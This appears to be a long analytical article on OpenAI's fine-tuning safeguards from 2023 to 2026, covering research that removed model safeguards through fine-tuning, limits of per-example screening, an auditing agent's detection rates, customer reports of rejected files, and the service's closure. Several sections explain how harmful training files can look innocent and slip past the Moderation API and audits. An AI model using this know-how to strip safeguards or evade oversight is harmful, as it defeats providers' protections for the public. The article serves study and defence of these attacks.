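
The 2025 tests suggest that OpenAI's checks stopped openly harmful files and some known approaches, but not researchers who looked for new ones. The checks are still useful, because finding a new approach takes more skill than copying an old one. Once someone publishes a new approach, however, that advantage depends on how fast the provider reacts. The result on GPT-4.1 is therefore arguably worse for OpenAI than the original 57%.

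### Signs of an unannounced safeguard

Oddly, a GPT-4o model became less likely to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning. *No, of Course I Can!* offers only a hypothesis, that OpenAI might moderate fine-tuned models more strictly than ordinary ones.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) saw the same thing in a different model, GPT-4o mini, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a June 2025 study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They fine-tuned the model on Alpaca and on Dolly, another public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, and the fine-tuned models complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. In the October 2023 study, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca had made it comply with more. The two studies used different test questions, but the change is good news for customers like the furniture retailer.

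OpenAI's evaluation of finished models can't fully explain this, because it can block a model but can't make one safer. Fraser and colleagues thought OpenAI might be adding safety examples during training, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues had proposed in 2023, or filtering the answers of fine-tuned models. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced such a measure, and without a date, outsiders can't tell whether it was a response to a disclosure.

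The fine-tuned models were safer in some respects, but when they complied with a request for hateful text, some of the results were more toxic than anything the original model produced. A provider that measured only how often a model refuses would miss this.

### Why a stricter screen is not enough

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has shown that stricter screening has a limit. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) studies "pointwise" checks, which separately judge each training example, or each question and answer once the model is in use.

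Suppose that a screen scores every example and flags those above a threshold, and that a harmful file contains only examples that could just as well appear in a harmless file. The screen will then flag the same proportion of examples in both files, wherever the provider sets the threshold. If it catches 30% of the examples in the harmful file, it will also flag 30% of those in the harmless one. A better classifier doesn't help, because the examples are harmful only in combination.

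Davies and colleagues showed that such files are possible in practice. Models fine-tuned with them on OpenAI's service answered harmful multiple-choice questions. The files also got past a stronger monitoring system that the team had built, which had caught other approaches. Answering multiple-choice questions is less dangerous than writing full instructions, so the experiment shows the limit of the checks more clearly than the danger.

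Existing classifiers often fall far short of this limit. Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's Moderation API on the eight harmful training files in their study, and it flagged nothing in most of them. One file was mostly examples from HelpSteer, a public dataset, with a small proportion of harmful ones added. The API flags 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a harmless passage about the fear of death, but none of the harmful additions. OpenAI's service accepted the file. A provider that tightened this screen would have rejected the file because of its harmless contents.

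### An auditor that can question the model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini proposed a check that covers the whole fine-tuning job. An auditing agent, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, investigates the job before the customer may use the fine-tuned model. The agent has access to the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The agent can use its tools in any order. It can read individual lines of the file, or have a cheaper model summarise the file in chunks of 100 examples so that it doesn't miss a few suspicious lines in a long file. It can ask both models the same question and compare the answers. It can also run Python code and a standard safety test of 330 harmful requests, which it can adapt to what it has found in the file.

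The agent improves on a fixed evaluation mainly because it can look for signs of a problem in the training file and then test the model for that problem. Most of the harmful models in the study looked fairly safe on ordinary test questions and misbehaved only when the questions matched their training.

For the trial, the researchers fine-tuned eight harmful models, using approaches from published research, and five benign ones. They chose difficult benign jobs, which included general instructions, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and deliberately insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones.

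The researchers then chose a score above which an audit counted as a detection. A lower threshold detects more harmful models but also blocks more benign ones. The table therefore gives the proportion of audits of harmful models that counted as detections at each of three false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
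| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training file and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus file summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

In the study's headline result, the agent detected the harmful model in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%) at a 1% false-alarm rate. That rate amounts to one false alarm in the 100 benign audits. With a threshold high enough to avoid it, the agent would have detected only 6.2% of the harmful models. The detection rate in the fourth row is lower at 1% but depends much less on the threshold.

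One false alarm in 100 audits also gives only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Even if the audits were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from well below 0.1% to about 5%. They were not fully independent, because they covered only five models. A provider would also receive many kinds of file that the study did not include.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate would mean

OpenAI's customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024, so 100,000 fine-tuning jobs is a realistic number. If 1 in 1,000 of those jobs were malicious, which is an invented figure, the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and raise false alarms on about 1,000 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 1 in 19 flagged jobs would be malicious.

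A provider could hardly block all of these automatically. It could have staff review the flagged jobs, which would be far easier than reviewing 100,000. It could also combine several audits of the same job. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits per job and gave the reports to another agent, which investigated further and gave the final score. With access only to the training file and the two models, this method detected 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for single audits with the same access.

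Some false alarms were partly justified. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent. Training on Alpaca can also weaken refusals. The researchers called these models benign because the customer would have meant no harm, but a provider also wants to know whether a model is safe. Flagging the retailer's model could be a false alarm about the customer's intent and still correctly identify an unsafe model. A provider would probably want to help the retailer fix its model, but investigate a malicious customer.

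A capable auditing agent can sometimes get a safe model to give a harmful answer and then wrongly blame the fine-tuning. Customers might also try to mislead the agent. The researchers' attempts to distract it failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

An audit using only the training file and questions to both models took several minutes and cost about $1, which Egler and colleagues note is less than 1% of the $120 that their average fine-tuning job cost. But at OpenAI's August 2024 price for GPT-4o, training on a small customer's file of 100,000 tokens cost $7.50, so an audit would add 13%. The $1 audit also detected only 20.3% of harmful models at a 1% false-alarm rate. The version that detected 56.2% used more tools and cost more, and the ten-audit version would cost at least $10.

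The researchers say the agent needs more work before a provider could rely on it, because attackers could still often evade it. An attacker who made three attempts, each with an independent 56.2% chance of detection, would get at least one model through 82% of the time. The agent would be much more useful if the provider closed the account after the first detection.

### How much a safety score can move

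Any check on a finished model needs a repeatable score. To test repeatability, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned 150 checkpoints from two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories and recorded the proportion it fulfilled. An automated judge, which had agreed well with people in earlier tests, decided which answers fulfilled the request.

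Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets made the models substantially more harmful every time. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed used in training. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four epochs on Dolly with the same data and settings scored either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

Scores also varied when the researchers repeated the test on the same model, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model refused a request for racist abuse in one run and wrote it in another. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0 (temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token), but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with only one model could have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

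These results complicate the use of a threshold like OpenAI's. A model can already pass or fail because of chance in the test, and Fraser and colleagues' results show that training twice on the same file can produce models that actually differ in safety. The provider could run the test several times and average the results, which would reduce the variation from testing but not from training.

The researchers recommend testing a model at every setting that users can choose, since a model that behaves well at a temperature of 0 may not do so at 0.7. OpenAI does not appear to have published the settings it uses for its tests.

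The same caution applies to studies of attacks and defences. A gap like the one between 4.3% and 8.6% in the February tests could partly reflect the random seed. Fraser and colleagues ask researchers to train each model several times before claiming one defence is better than another. They tested small models in English, so their own results may not carry over to much larger models or other languages.

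They also tested whether the damage came from the training process or from the data by fine-tuning the Llama model on answers it had written itself. After five epochs, the model was only slightly more harmful than the original, a much smaller increase than training on answers written by people caused. New content or format in the examples therefore seems to cause most of the damage. This is a problem for providers, because customers pay for fine-tuning to teach a model something new.

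### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have tried to avoid judging the customer's file. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), from September, proposes strengthening a model once, before any customer trains it. The provider simulates the disturbance that harmful fine-tuning would cause and trains the model to withstand it. The defence combines a method that steadies the model's internal representations with one that changes how its weights respond to harmful examples. The provider then offers the same model to everyone, without needing access to customers' data, and the model costs no more to run.

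Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, instead change the training. Their defence dates from November and focuses on harmful computer code. The provider first prepares its own safety questions and the refusals it wants to keep. During training, the loss combines the usual term for the customer's answers with extra terms that preserve the model's refusals. The provider doesn't need to recognise which examples are harmful, and the method is designed to handle a file in which every example is harmful.

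This suits hosted fine-tuning well, because the customer can't remove the extra terms. It could also reduce false rejections, since a provider that trusted the defence could accept files it now blocks. The hard part will probably be deciding how much weight to give the refusals, because too much may make the model learn the customer's task badly and too little will weaken the safeguards.

Other proposals look for evidence of misuse in the finished model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probes detected one family of misuse with over 99% accuracy, including variants not seen in training. This figure is not comparable to the auditing agent's 56.2%, because the agent had to deal with many kinds of misuse and accuracy doesn't measure how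 many honest customers a check would block.

*CANARY* (June 2026) aims to detect harmful fine-tuning without labelled examples, even when too little of the training data is harmful for its effects to show up in a model's answers. The researchers tested it on synthetic medical advice, so it is unclear how well it would work on the variety of files that a provider receives. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (October 2026) also looks for signs of harmful training inside the model.

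*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), also from October, describes an audit of more than 200 models for biased content planted in a particular task. The audit produced few false alarms on clean models, but it missed most of the compromised models when the researchers left the affected task off the list of tasks to check. It also needs the original model for comparison, and it can mistake words learned from ordinary fine-tuning for planted ones.

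Providers can meet some of these requirements more easily than outside auditors can. A provider of hosted fine-tuning always has the original model and the training file, so it knows roughly which tasks the customer trained on. It would still have to separate harmful changes from the harmless ones that every customer makes, which the researchers found difficult.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have announced that they use any of these methods. Carlini works at Anthropic, and the company's fellowship programme helped to fund the work on auditing agents, but that is not evidence that Anthropic audits customers' models this way. False alarms are a more likely obstacle than time. A provider that adopted the agent as it stood in 2025 would have to block or review about 1 in every 100 honest jobs. The simplest audit by an agent takes several minutes, compared with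 13 minutes for OpenAI's own evaluation in a job log that Fraser and colleagues published.

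## 2024 to 2026: Rejected training files and action against accounts

While researchers kept finding ways past OpenAI's checks, customers on the company's developer forum reported from 2024 onwards that it had rejected training files they considered harmless, usually without telling them which examples were at fault. These posts can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI blocked legitimate work, because people rarely post about successful jobs, outsiders can't inspect most of the files, and customers whose jobs have just failed are not neutral judges of their data. But the posts are useful evidence of how the screening worked and when it changed.

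### Files that passed the Moderation API

In the months after GPT-4o mini came out in July 2024, an academic reported in the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* that OpenAI had refused to fine-tune the model to classify political discourse, a task it had accepted for GPT-3.5. The training examples included some crude language. OpenAI support advised removing problematic examples and checking the data with the Moderation API. The academic objected that dropping examples would make the new model impossible to compare with earlier ones. Support encouraged another attempt, so the academic tried SemEval 2018, a public benchmark for detecting the stance a tweet takes, but OpenAI refused that too.

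Other customers in the thread had already tried the Moderation API, as advised, without success. One removed the 17 of 900 examples that it flagged, but OpenAI still refused the rest. Another reported that no example scored above 0.12 in any category, on a scale from 0 to 1. A third had managed to train on some examples that the API flagged. So a file could pass the Moderation API and still fail OpenAI's screen, and apparently flagged examples could pass the screen.

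Some customers deleted most of their training data. One cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it, deleting every conversation in which any message scored above 0.001 and then a few more lines that mentioned politics. In the thread *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, another customer kept only 6% of the original examples, and OpenAI still rejected the file. A participant in the same thread was training GPT-4o on images. OpenAI normally left out images that broke its rules and trained on the rest, but this job failed because too many files "were skipped due to moderation".

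Political content may explain part of the mismatch. OpenAI's evaluation of finished models has a category for propaganda, which the Moderation API lacks. If OpenAI's screen for training files has a similar category, the Moderation API could not have flagged the problem for customers with political data, such as the one training on election campaign emails. Customers also could not run OpenAI's GPT-4 screen themselves.

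The posts vary in quality. The customer who started the thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, last active on 29 August 2025, published the script used to check the data. The script joined all the messages in a conversation into one text before scoring it, so it could have missed a single bad message among many harmless ones. The customer also wrote first that the API had flagged nothing and then that it had flagged "hardly anything". The file may well have been clean, but this test doesn't establish that.

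### Changes that OpenAI did not announce

In *Fine-tuning blocked*, last active on 17 October 2025, a customer reported that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 "without any problem" but refused the same file for GPT-4.1, its two smaller versions and every GPT-4o model. This looks more like a difference between models than a change over time. OpenAI seems to have still applied a looser standard to GPT-3.5, which is reasonable if a more capable model can do more harm once its refusals are gone.

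The October 2023 disclosure by Qi, Zeng and colleagues does not easily explain the stricter screen, because they had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that apparently kept the looser screen. OpenAI may instead have extended to the GPT-4o models the filter that it added to GPT-4 fine-tuning after the report by Zhan and colleagues. The stricter screen would then be an indirect result of a disclosure, but there is no direct evidence for this.

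*Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, posted on 1 July 2025, is better evidence of a change over time. OpenAI was refusing nearly every job from the customer who posted it, although all of the data had been used in earlier jobs without trouble. A participant in the October thread similarly complained of having "the same data set blocked a month later".

Some of these reversals could be chance. The July customer ran two jobs at once with the same examples, differing only in how the file labelled the instructions to the model, and OpenAI completed one and refused the other. Either the label mattered or the screen can give different results for the same data. A screen that relies on a language model can classify a borderline example differently each time. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI allows 10 flagged examples and a file contains 100 borderline ones, each with a 10% chance of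 being flagged, two screenings would disagree about half the time. But chance is unlikely to explain why OpenAI refused nearly all of a customer's jobs when the same data had always passed before.

OpenAI's evaluation of finished models also changed without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. When the model failed the evaluation, the customer retrained on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same seed and settings, but the new model failed too. Keeping the seed the same mattered because Fraser and colleagues had found that changing it alone can alter a fine-tuned model's safety score. The customer asked whether OpenAI had changed something.

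The reply, written on OpenAI's behalf, thanked the customer for "flagging this issue" and announced an update to stop it from happening again. It said new jobs should work, but the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected one. The reply is an unusually clear acknowledgement that OpenAI was at fault, but it doesn't explain whether OpenAI had made the evaluation stricter or had broken it. Outsiders learned of the problem and the repair only because the customer complained.

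On other occasions the evaluation itself failed. On 12 February 2026, a customer posted the log described earlier, in which an internal error stopped the test after training had finished. Several others reported the same failure with unrelated datasets, and one wrote that it had begun within the previous 24 hours. The OpenAI Developer Community forum's topic list includes a similar complaint from 12 May 2026 about GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. These customers had no model to use, even though the failures were not judgements about their data.

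### A disputed $500 job

In 2026, a customer reported in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* that OpenAI had flagged a $500 fine-tuning job for harassment. The training data taught the model a specialised programming language and, according to the customer, didn't contain "a single negative word". The customer had spent about $35,000 with OpenAI over the previous year and had tolerated earlier false flags on $5 jobs.

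OpenAI may have been right about this model even if the customer was right about the data. The block probably came from OpenAI's evaluation of the finished model, because OpenAI names the failed categories after that evaluation, while its usual message about a rejected file names none. Even harmless training on a programming language may have made the model less reluctant to write abuse. The customer couldn't settle that by inspecting the training file, but OpenAI could have by showing some of the answers that failed.

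A reply on the forum apologised and asked the customer to file a support request. OpenAI's automated support then said that OpenAI had never charged the customer, because the job had failed. The main loss was therefore the week the customer had by then spent trying again, with jobs stuck at the stage where OpenAI validates the files.

### Warnings and loss of access

OpenAI publishes separate rules for fine-tuned models, for requests to GPT-5 and for accounts in general. They are easy to confuse because all concern harmful content and some lead to a loss of access.

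| Rules | What they cover | What OpenAI does | Time to correct the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fine-tuning guide | The finished model | Blocks the model and names the failed categories | None stated |
| OpenAI's safety checks for GPT-5 | Requests to GPT-5 | Returns an error and emails a warning after repeated high-risk requests, then ends the organisation's access to GPT-5 | Usually seven days |
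| OpenAI's account rules | Any use of an account | Warns the customer, suspends the account temporarily or closes it | Whatever the warning states |

The seven-day period appears only in the GPT-5 rules. OpenAI introduced these rules with that model in August 2025 to stop people from obtaining hazardous information, and it currently singles out suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. In a June 2026 version, OpenAI headed the rules "Safety classifiers for GPT-5 and forward" and referred readers elsewhere for fine-tuning. By then, customers could fine-tune only the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, so the GPT-5 rules, as written, did not apply to fine-tuned models.

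The same rules recommend, but don't require, safety identifiers, which let OpenAI act against one person instead of a whole organisation. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models attaches a stable code to each user's requests, preferably a scrambled version of an email address or user name so that OpenAI doesn't receive personal information. If OpenAI is confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block that code, which it currently can't unblock. If it is less sure, it may delay an answer while it runs more checks. The company must stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

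Identifiers help a business whose own customers misbehave, but they do little about misuse of fine-tuning, where the organisation itself chooses the training file. The furniture retailer could use them to isolate one abusive shopper, but OpenAI would learn nothing from them about what the retailer had uploaded.

OpenAI's general account rules could cover fine-tuning. The listed reasons for a warning include "Attempts to bypass safety filters, content restrictions, or other safeguards", and training a model to stop refusing would seem to qualify. Continued violations can lead to permanent account closure, though the customer can appeal. OpenAI doesn't state whether a refused training file or a blocked model counts as a violation. The customer with the $500 job had several earlier flags and could still submit new jobs, so repeated blocks evidently don't always lead to account closure.

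### No documented suspension over fine-tuning

There appears to be no documented case of OpenAI suspending an account because of a fine-tuning job. The closest is a second-hand remark by a forum member in *Open AI account blocked without clear reason*, who mentions "the person doing fine-tuning getting banned and credits taken for 'distillation'". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI's guide recommends it for making a smaller OpenAI model imitate a larger one, so a ban would presumably have been for some other use, such as training a competitor's model. Even if the remark is accurate, it does not describe a ban for removing safeguards.

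OpenAI may still have suspended customers over fine-tuning. A developer in Kazakhstan wrote in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that OpenAI had closed the developer's API organisation on 30 March 2026 without naming the policy at issue, and had rejected an appeal in less than 24 hours. A customer who lost an account over a training file might likewise never learn the reason. Someone who had deliberately removed a model's safeguards would also have little reason to complain in public.

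### Who had to prove their identity

*OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported on 14 April 2025 that OpenAI had published its page on organisation verification the week before. OpenAI seems to have required verification for only one fine-tuning service, reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini. Its announcements of supervised and preference fine-tuning included no identity requirement. Nearly all published work on removing safeguards from OpenAI's models used supervised fine-tuning, which customers could therefore do without showing an ID.

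OpenAI had an outside company, Persona, run the check, which caused problems for some honest customers. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, several customers described expired links that they could not renew, and one had failed the check because their driving licence came out blurry. After the May announcement, a developer hoped to get such features some day without handing over government ID, because "the risk is a smidge too high". In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-standing customer complained of being refused without a reason, even though their ID had passed. Other customers, including the safety researcher mentioned earlier, were approved immediately.

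A 2026 version of OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* adds checks on the business itself for some products, such as a review of its registration documents. It also limits each person to verifying one account or organisation, whereas the original rule allowed another after 90 days. Nobody can manually override a refusal, and OpenAI does not explain its decision further. A refused customer keeps any access it already had.

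### Why both complaints can be true

Customers complain that OpenAI's checks block honest work, and researchers have shown that the checks miss determined attackers. Both can be true because malicious training files often look more innocent than honest ones. An academic who studies political abuse has to include examples of it in the training file. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can choose any data and will prefer data that looks innocent. Egler and colleagues tested one such file, in which the Moderation API flagged only harmless examples.

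Honest customers also have less freedom to change their training data. The academic couldn't replace the tweets with milder text without changing the research, whereas an attacker can try a different file. Much of the burden of a stricter screen therefore falls on honest customers with unusual data.

The evidence that moderation misses harmful training files is stronger than the evidence that it rejects safe ones. Researchers demonstrated the misses in published experiments, while the claims of false rejections rest mostly on one customer's word, and at least the $500 case may not have been a false rejection. Still, OpenAI accepts that its moderation makes such mistakes. In *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, which concerns its web page for trying out models, OpenAI says it flags some safe text in order to miss less harmful text. The same preference would be understandable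 in fine-tuning, where one missed file can produce a model that answers thousands of harmful requests.

Closing an account after a detection would deter repeated attacks, but honest customers may also need several attempts. OpenAI doesn't identify the offending lines, so some of these customers submitted a file piece by piece until they found which part caused the rejection. This must look to OpenAI much like an attacker probing the screen. Closing accounts automatically after a few rejections would therefore punish many of the customers who had tried hardest to comply.

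Human reviewers could tell some of these cases apart. OpenAI runs a special access programme for life scientists who need less restricted models, but it doesn't appear to offer an equivalent for fine-tuning. One participant in the 2024 thread had emailed the researcher access and safety teams, and neither had replied a month later.

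## 2026: OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would close self-serve fine-tuning in stages over eight months. The service lets customers fine-tune models without help from the company's staff. By late November, OpenAI had not changed the dates, but it had decided to retire the last models that customers had trained, so the service will be of little use by the time it closes.

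### The timetable

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of products due for retirement, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start fine-tuning jobs from 7 May. From 2 July, the same applied to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no customers will be able to start new jobs.

The July condition was easy to meet. The 60 days began on 3 May, so a customer who read the notice could apparently keep access by sending one request to an old fine-tuned model before July. Because the rule was based on customers' activity and not their conduct, a customer whose files OpenAI had repeatedly rejected could keep access, while one that had carefully trained a single model and left it idle would lose it.

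Existing fine-tuned models keep working for as long as their base model, the ordinary model that the customer started from. OpenAI's wording on this confused people because it promised that fine-tuned models would run until their base models were "deprecated". By OpenAI's own definition, a model is deprecated as soon as its retirement is announced, usually months before it is switched off. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) pointed out that several base models were already deprecated and their fine-tuned versions still worked. By 18 November, OpenAI had clarified that fine-tuned versions follow the same shutdown schedule as their base models.

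OpenAI was due to shut down the first large group of fine-tuned models on 23 October 2026. The group included versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older text models. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed these from its list of upcoming shutdowns, so it presumably switched them off on schedule. That would also have ended reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI, because o4-mini was the only model that customers could train with a grader.

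On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warned website owners that their software might depend on one of these models without their knowing. The notice was more serious for fine-tuning customers, because these were the last base models they had. If the furniture retailer trains a GPT-4.1 mini model on 1 December, it can use the model for about six weeks. A model trained on the last permitted day would work for about a week.

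OpenAI gave three months' notice for the four models. Its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and it does not appear to have explained why the notice was shorter. The company says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity through its sales team.

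### Signs before May

OpenAI had stopped extending fine-tuning to new models almost a year earlier. The latest fine-tuning entry in its changelog is from 4 June 2025, when the company added preference fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 models. The GPT-5 family came out that August without fine-tuning, and the changelog lists none for any GPT-5 or GPT-6 model up to 25 November 2026. In early 2026, a customer asked in the forum thread *With gpt-4o being deprecated* what would happen to fine-tuned GPT-4o models "given there is no fine tuning on 5".

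Even so, OpenAI was promoting fine-tuning to businesses in 2025. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, notes that the company's report on AI in business that year made fine-tuning one of its seven lessons and compared it to having a suit tailored.

OpenAI gave the clearest warning on 22 April 2026, when it announced the October shutdowns. Customers on its developer forum asked whether it was removing fine-tuning altogether. Someone replied that it was not, although OpenAI's recommended substitutes, the GPT-5 models, could not be fine-tuned. One customer answered that GPT-5 nano would not do their classification task correctly without tuning. OpenAI announced the closure 15 days after the April notice. Whoever replied may not have known about the decision, but a customer who relied on the reply could have paid for training in a service that was about to close.

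### OpenAI's stated reasons

OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes in part. The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models" and that prompting, in which customers put instructions in each request instead of changing the model's weights, had become cheaper and faster. As a result, it said, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". According to Sawers, OpenAI also confirmed that it would add no new models or features during the wind-down.

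OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in the note it added on 8 May to its 2024 announcement of GPT-4o fine-tuning. Neither the note nor the quoted parts of the email mention safety, misuse or research on removing safeguards.

### Better models and cheaper prompts

The first of these reasons is plausible for the uses OpenAI advertised in 2023, which mostly concerned the form of answers. A model that follows instructions well can get the form right from a prompt.

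Prices support the second reason. Fine-tuning appealed to customers partly because it let them cut their prompts by up to 90%. Suppose the retailer needs a 2,000-token prompt with an ordinary model but only 200 tokens with a fine-tuned one. At the August 2024 price for a fine-tuned GPT-4o, $3.75 per million input tokens, the short prompt costs $0.00075. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for GPT-4o, costs $0.10 per million, so the long prompt costs $0.0002. That is about a quarter as much, before any discount for reusing the same prompt. Luna came out in September, so OpenAI could not have cited this price in May, but the comparison shows how little of the saving remains.

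Customers must also replace a fine-tuned model when the provider retires its base model. This means training again, passing the provider's checks again and testing the result. Instructions kept in a prompt can be tried on the next model the same day, although the wording may need adjusting.

In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who creates fictional characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 wrote that prompting did not produce a consistent personality, even with documents retrieved to help the model. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), a commentary published three days after the notice, suggests that the large developers are fitting their models to a few uses, such as coding, and to their own surrounding software, which makes the models less general. If so, some customers may need fine-tuning more than before. But OpenAI claimed only that fewer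 uses required it, and a few dissatisfied customers don't contradict that.

### Demand and cost

OpenAI has published no figures that would show a fall in demand, and its last known count of customers and models is from April 2024.

Microsoft's figures are more recent but vague. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), published in February, said that Microsoft would keep training open for longer and that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. At OpenAI's 2024 input price for a fine-tuned GPT-4o, each trillion tokens would bring in $3.75 million. This is a real business but a small one for companies of this size, and it seems to come from a small number of heavy users.

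Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, describing a similar split. Voss thinks a few specialised firms are training models more than ever, with their own staff and hardware, while most developers now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Voss and Sawers both have an interest in this account, since Sawers was writing for Tessl, which also sells such tools. Their account would still explain how demand for a self-serve product could fall while experts became more interested in training.

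The customer who quoted the email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. A participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspected that it wanted to save computing capacity, and thought the service might return once OpenAI had built more data centres. OpenAI has not confirmed either guess, but keeping old models running for a few customers does use machines that could run newer ones. In the April notice, OpenAI said that retiring old models would improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

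OpenAI may also have closed fine-tuning for ordinary commercial reasons, as part of a wider cut to its developer products. Between 24 March and 3 June 2026, it gave notice that it would end its video-generation service, its tool for storing reusable prompts, its platform for testing models and its tool for building agents. None of these changes a model's weights, so the research on fine-tuning cannot explain their closure.

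Cost alone doesn't settle why OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning, because Microsoft expanded access to fine-tuning for some of the same models. In April, Microsoft (2026) extended reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to customers in more than 13 regions at lower prices. However, Microsoft charges by the hour for hosting a fine-tuned model, whether or not anyone uses it, while OpenAI's 2024 announcement listed only per-token charges. Hosting rarely used models may therefore have been more profitable for Microsoft than for OpenAI.

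### Was safety a reason?

There is a reasonable case that the 2026 closure was the commercial result of an earlier safety decision. Researchers had removed safeguards through OpenAI's service every year from 2023 to 2025, and Murphy and colleagues had found newer models more vulnerable than older ones. OpenAI might have decided, out of caution, not to offer fine-tuning for GPT-5, and a service limited to ageing models would then have lost its customers.

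The timetable offers little evidence that safety drove the closure. OpenAI shut out new customers at once, which would stop an attacker from opening an account to remove safeguards, but any company winding down a product would do the same. Existing customers could continue for eight months, and OpenAI announced no stricter checks for them. Research teams that had removed safeguards could have kept training models if they had stayed active. OpenAI's notice policy allows faster closures on safety grounds, but OpenAI did not use that provision for fine-tuning.

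Microsoft's behaviour is also evidence against the broader explanation. On 30 May, about three weeks after OpenAI's notice, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from private preview to "gated GA", a full commercial release with restricted access. GPT-5 is OpenAI's model, so OpenAI probably did not object to all training of it by outsiders. It may still have objected to letting every paying customer train the model, and Microsoft's restrictions on access would be consistent with that.

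By the grades used for earlier measures, there is no evidence that OpenAI closed the service in response to the disclosures. The most likely explanation is the one OpenAI gave, along with the cost of maintaining old models, which it did not mention. Safety may partly explain why OpenAI never added GPT-5 to the service, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed this.

### What customers could still train

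By December 2026, OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers could apparently train only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Fine-tuning of closed models was more widely available from other hosts, although the evidence for them is about six months older.

| Host | Closed models customers could train | Who could train them | Known checks | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Existing active customers, until 6 January 2027 | Training-file screening and a 13-category test of the finished model | November 2026 |
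| Microsoft Azure | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini; GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini; GPT-5 | Azure customers; existing customers only for the GPT-4o models; restricted access for GPT-5 | Screening and a finished-model test, documented for the GPT-4o models; a safety evaluation of paused jobs | May 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini models | Any Google Cloud project, as of December 2025 | No mandatory check known | May 2026 |
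| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | AWS customers | Automated tests, with unpublished thresholds | May 2026 |

Microsoft probably offered less fine-tuning by December. It guaranteed GPT-4o training only until the end of September, and it ties training of the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini to the retirement of each base model on Azure. But it keeps fine-tuned models available for longer than OpenAI does. Customers can use a fine-tuned GPT-4o on Azure until 31 March 2027, 11 weeks after OpenAI switches off its fine-tuned GPT-4o models. They can use fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models for a year after training ends.

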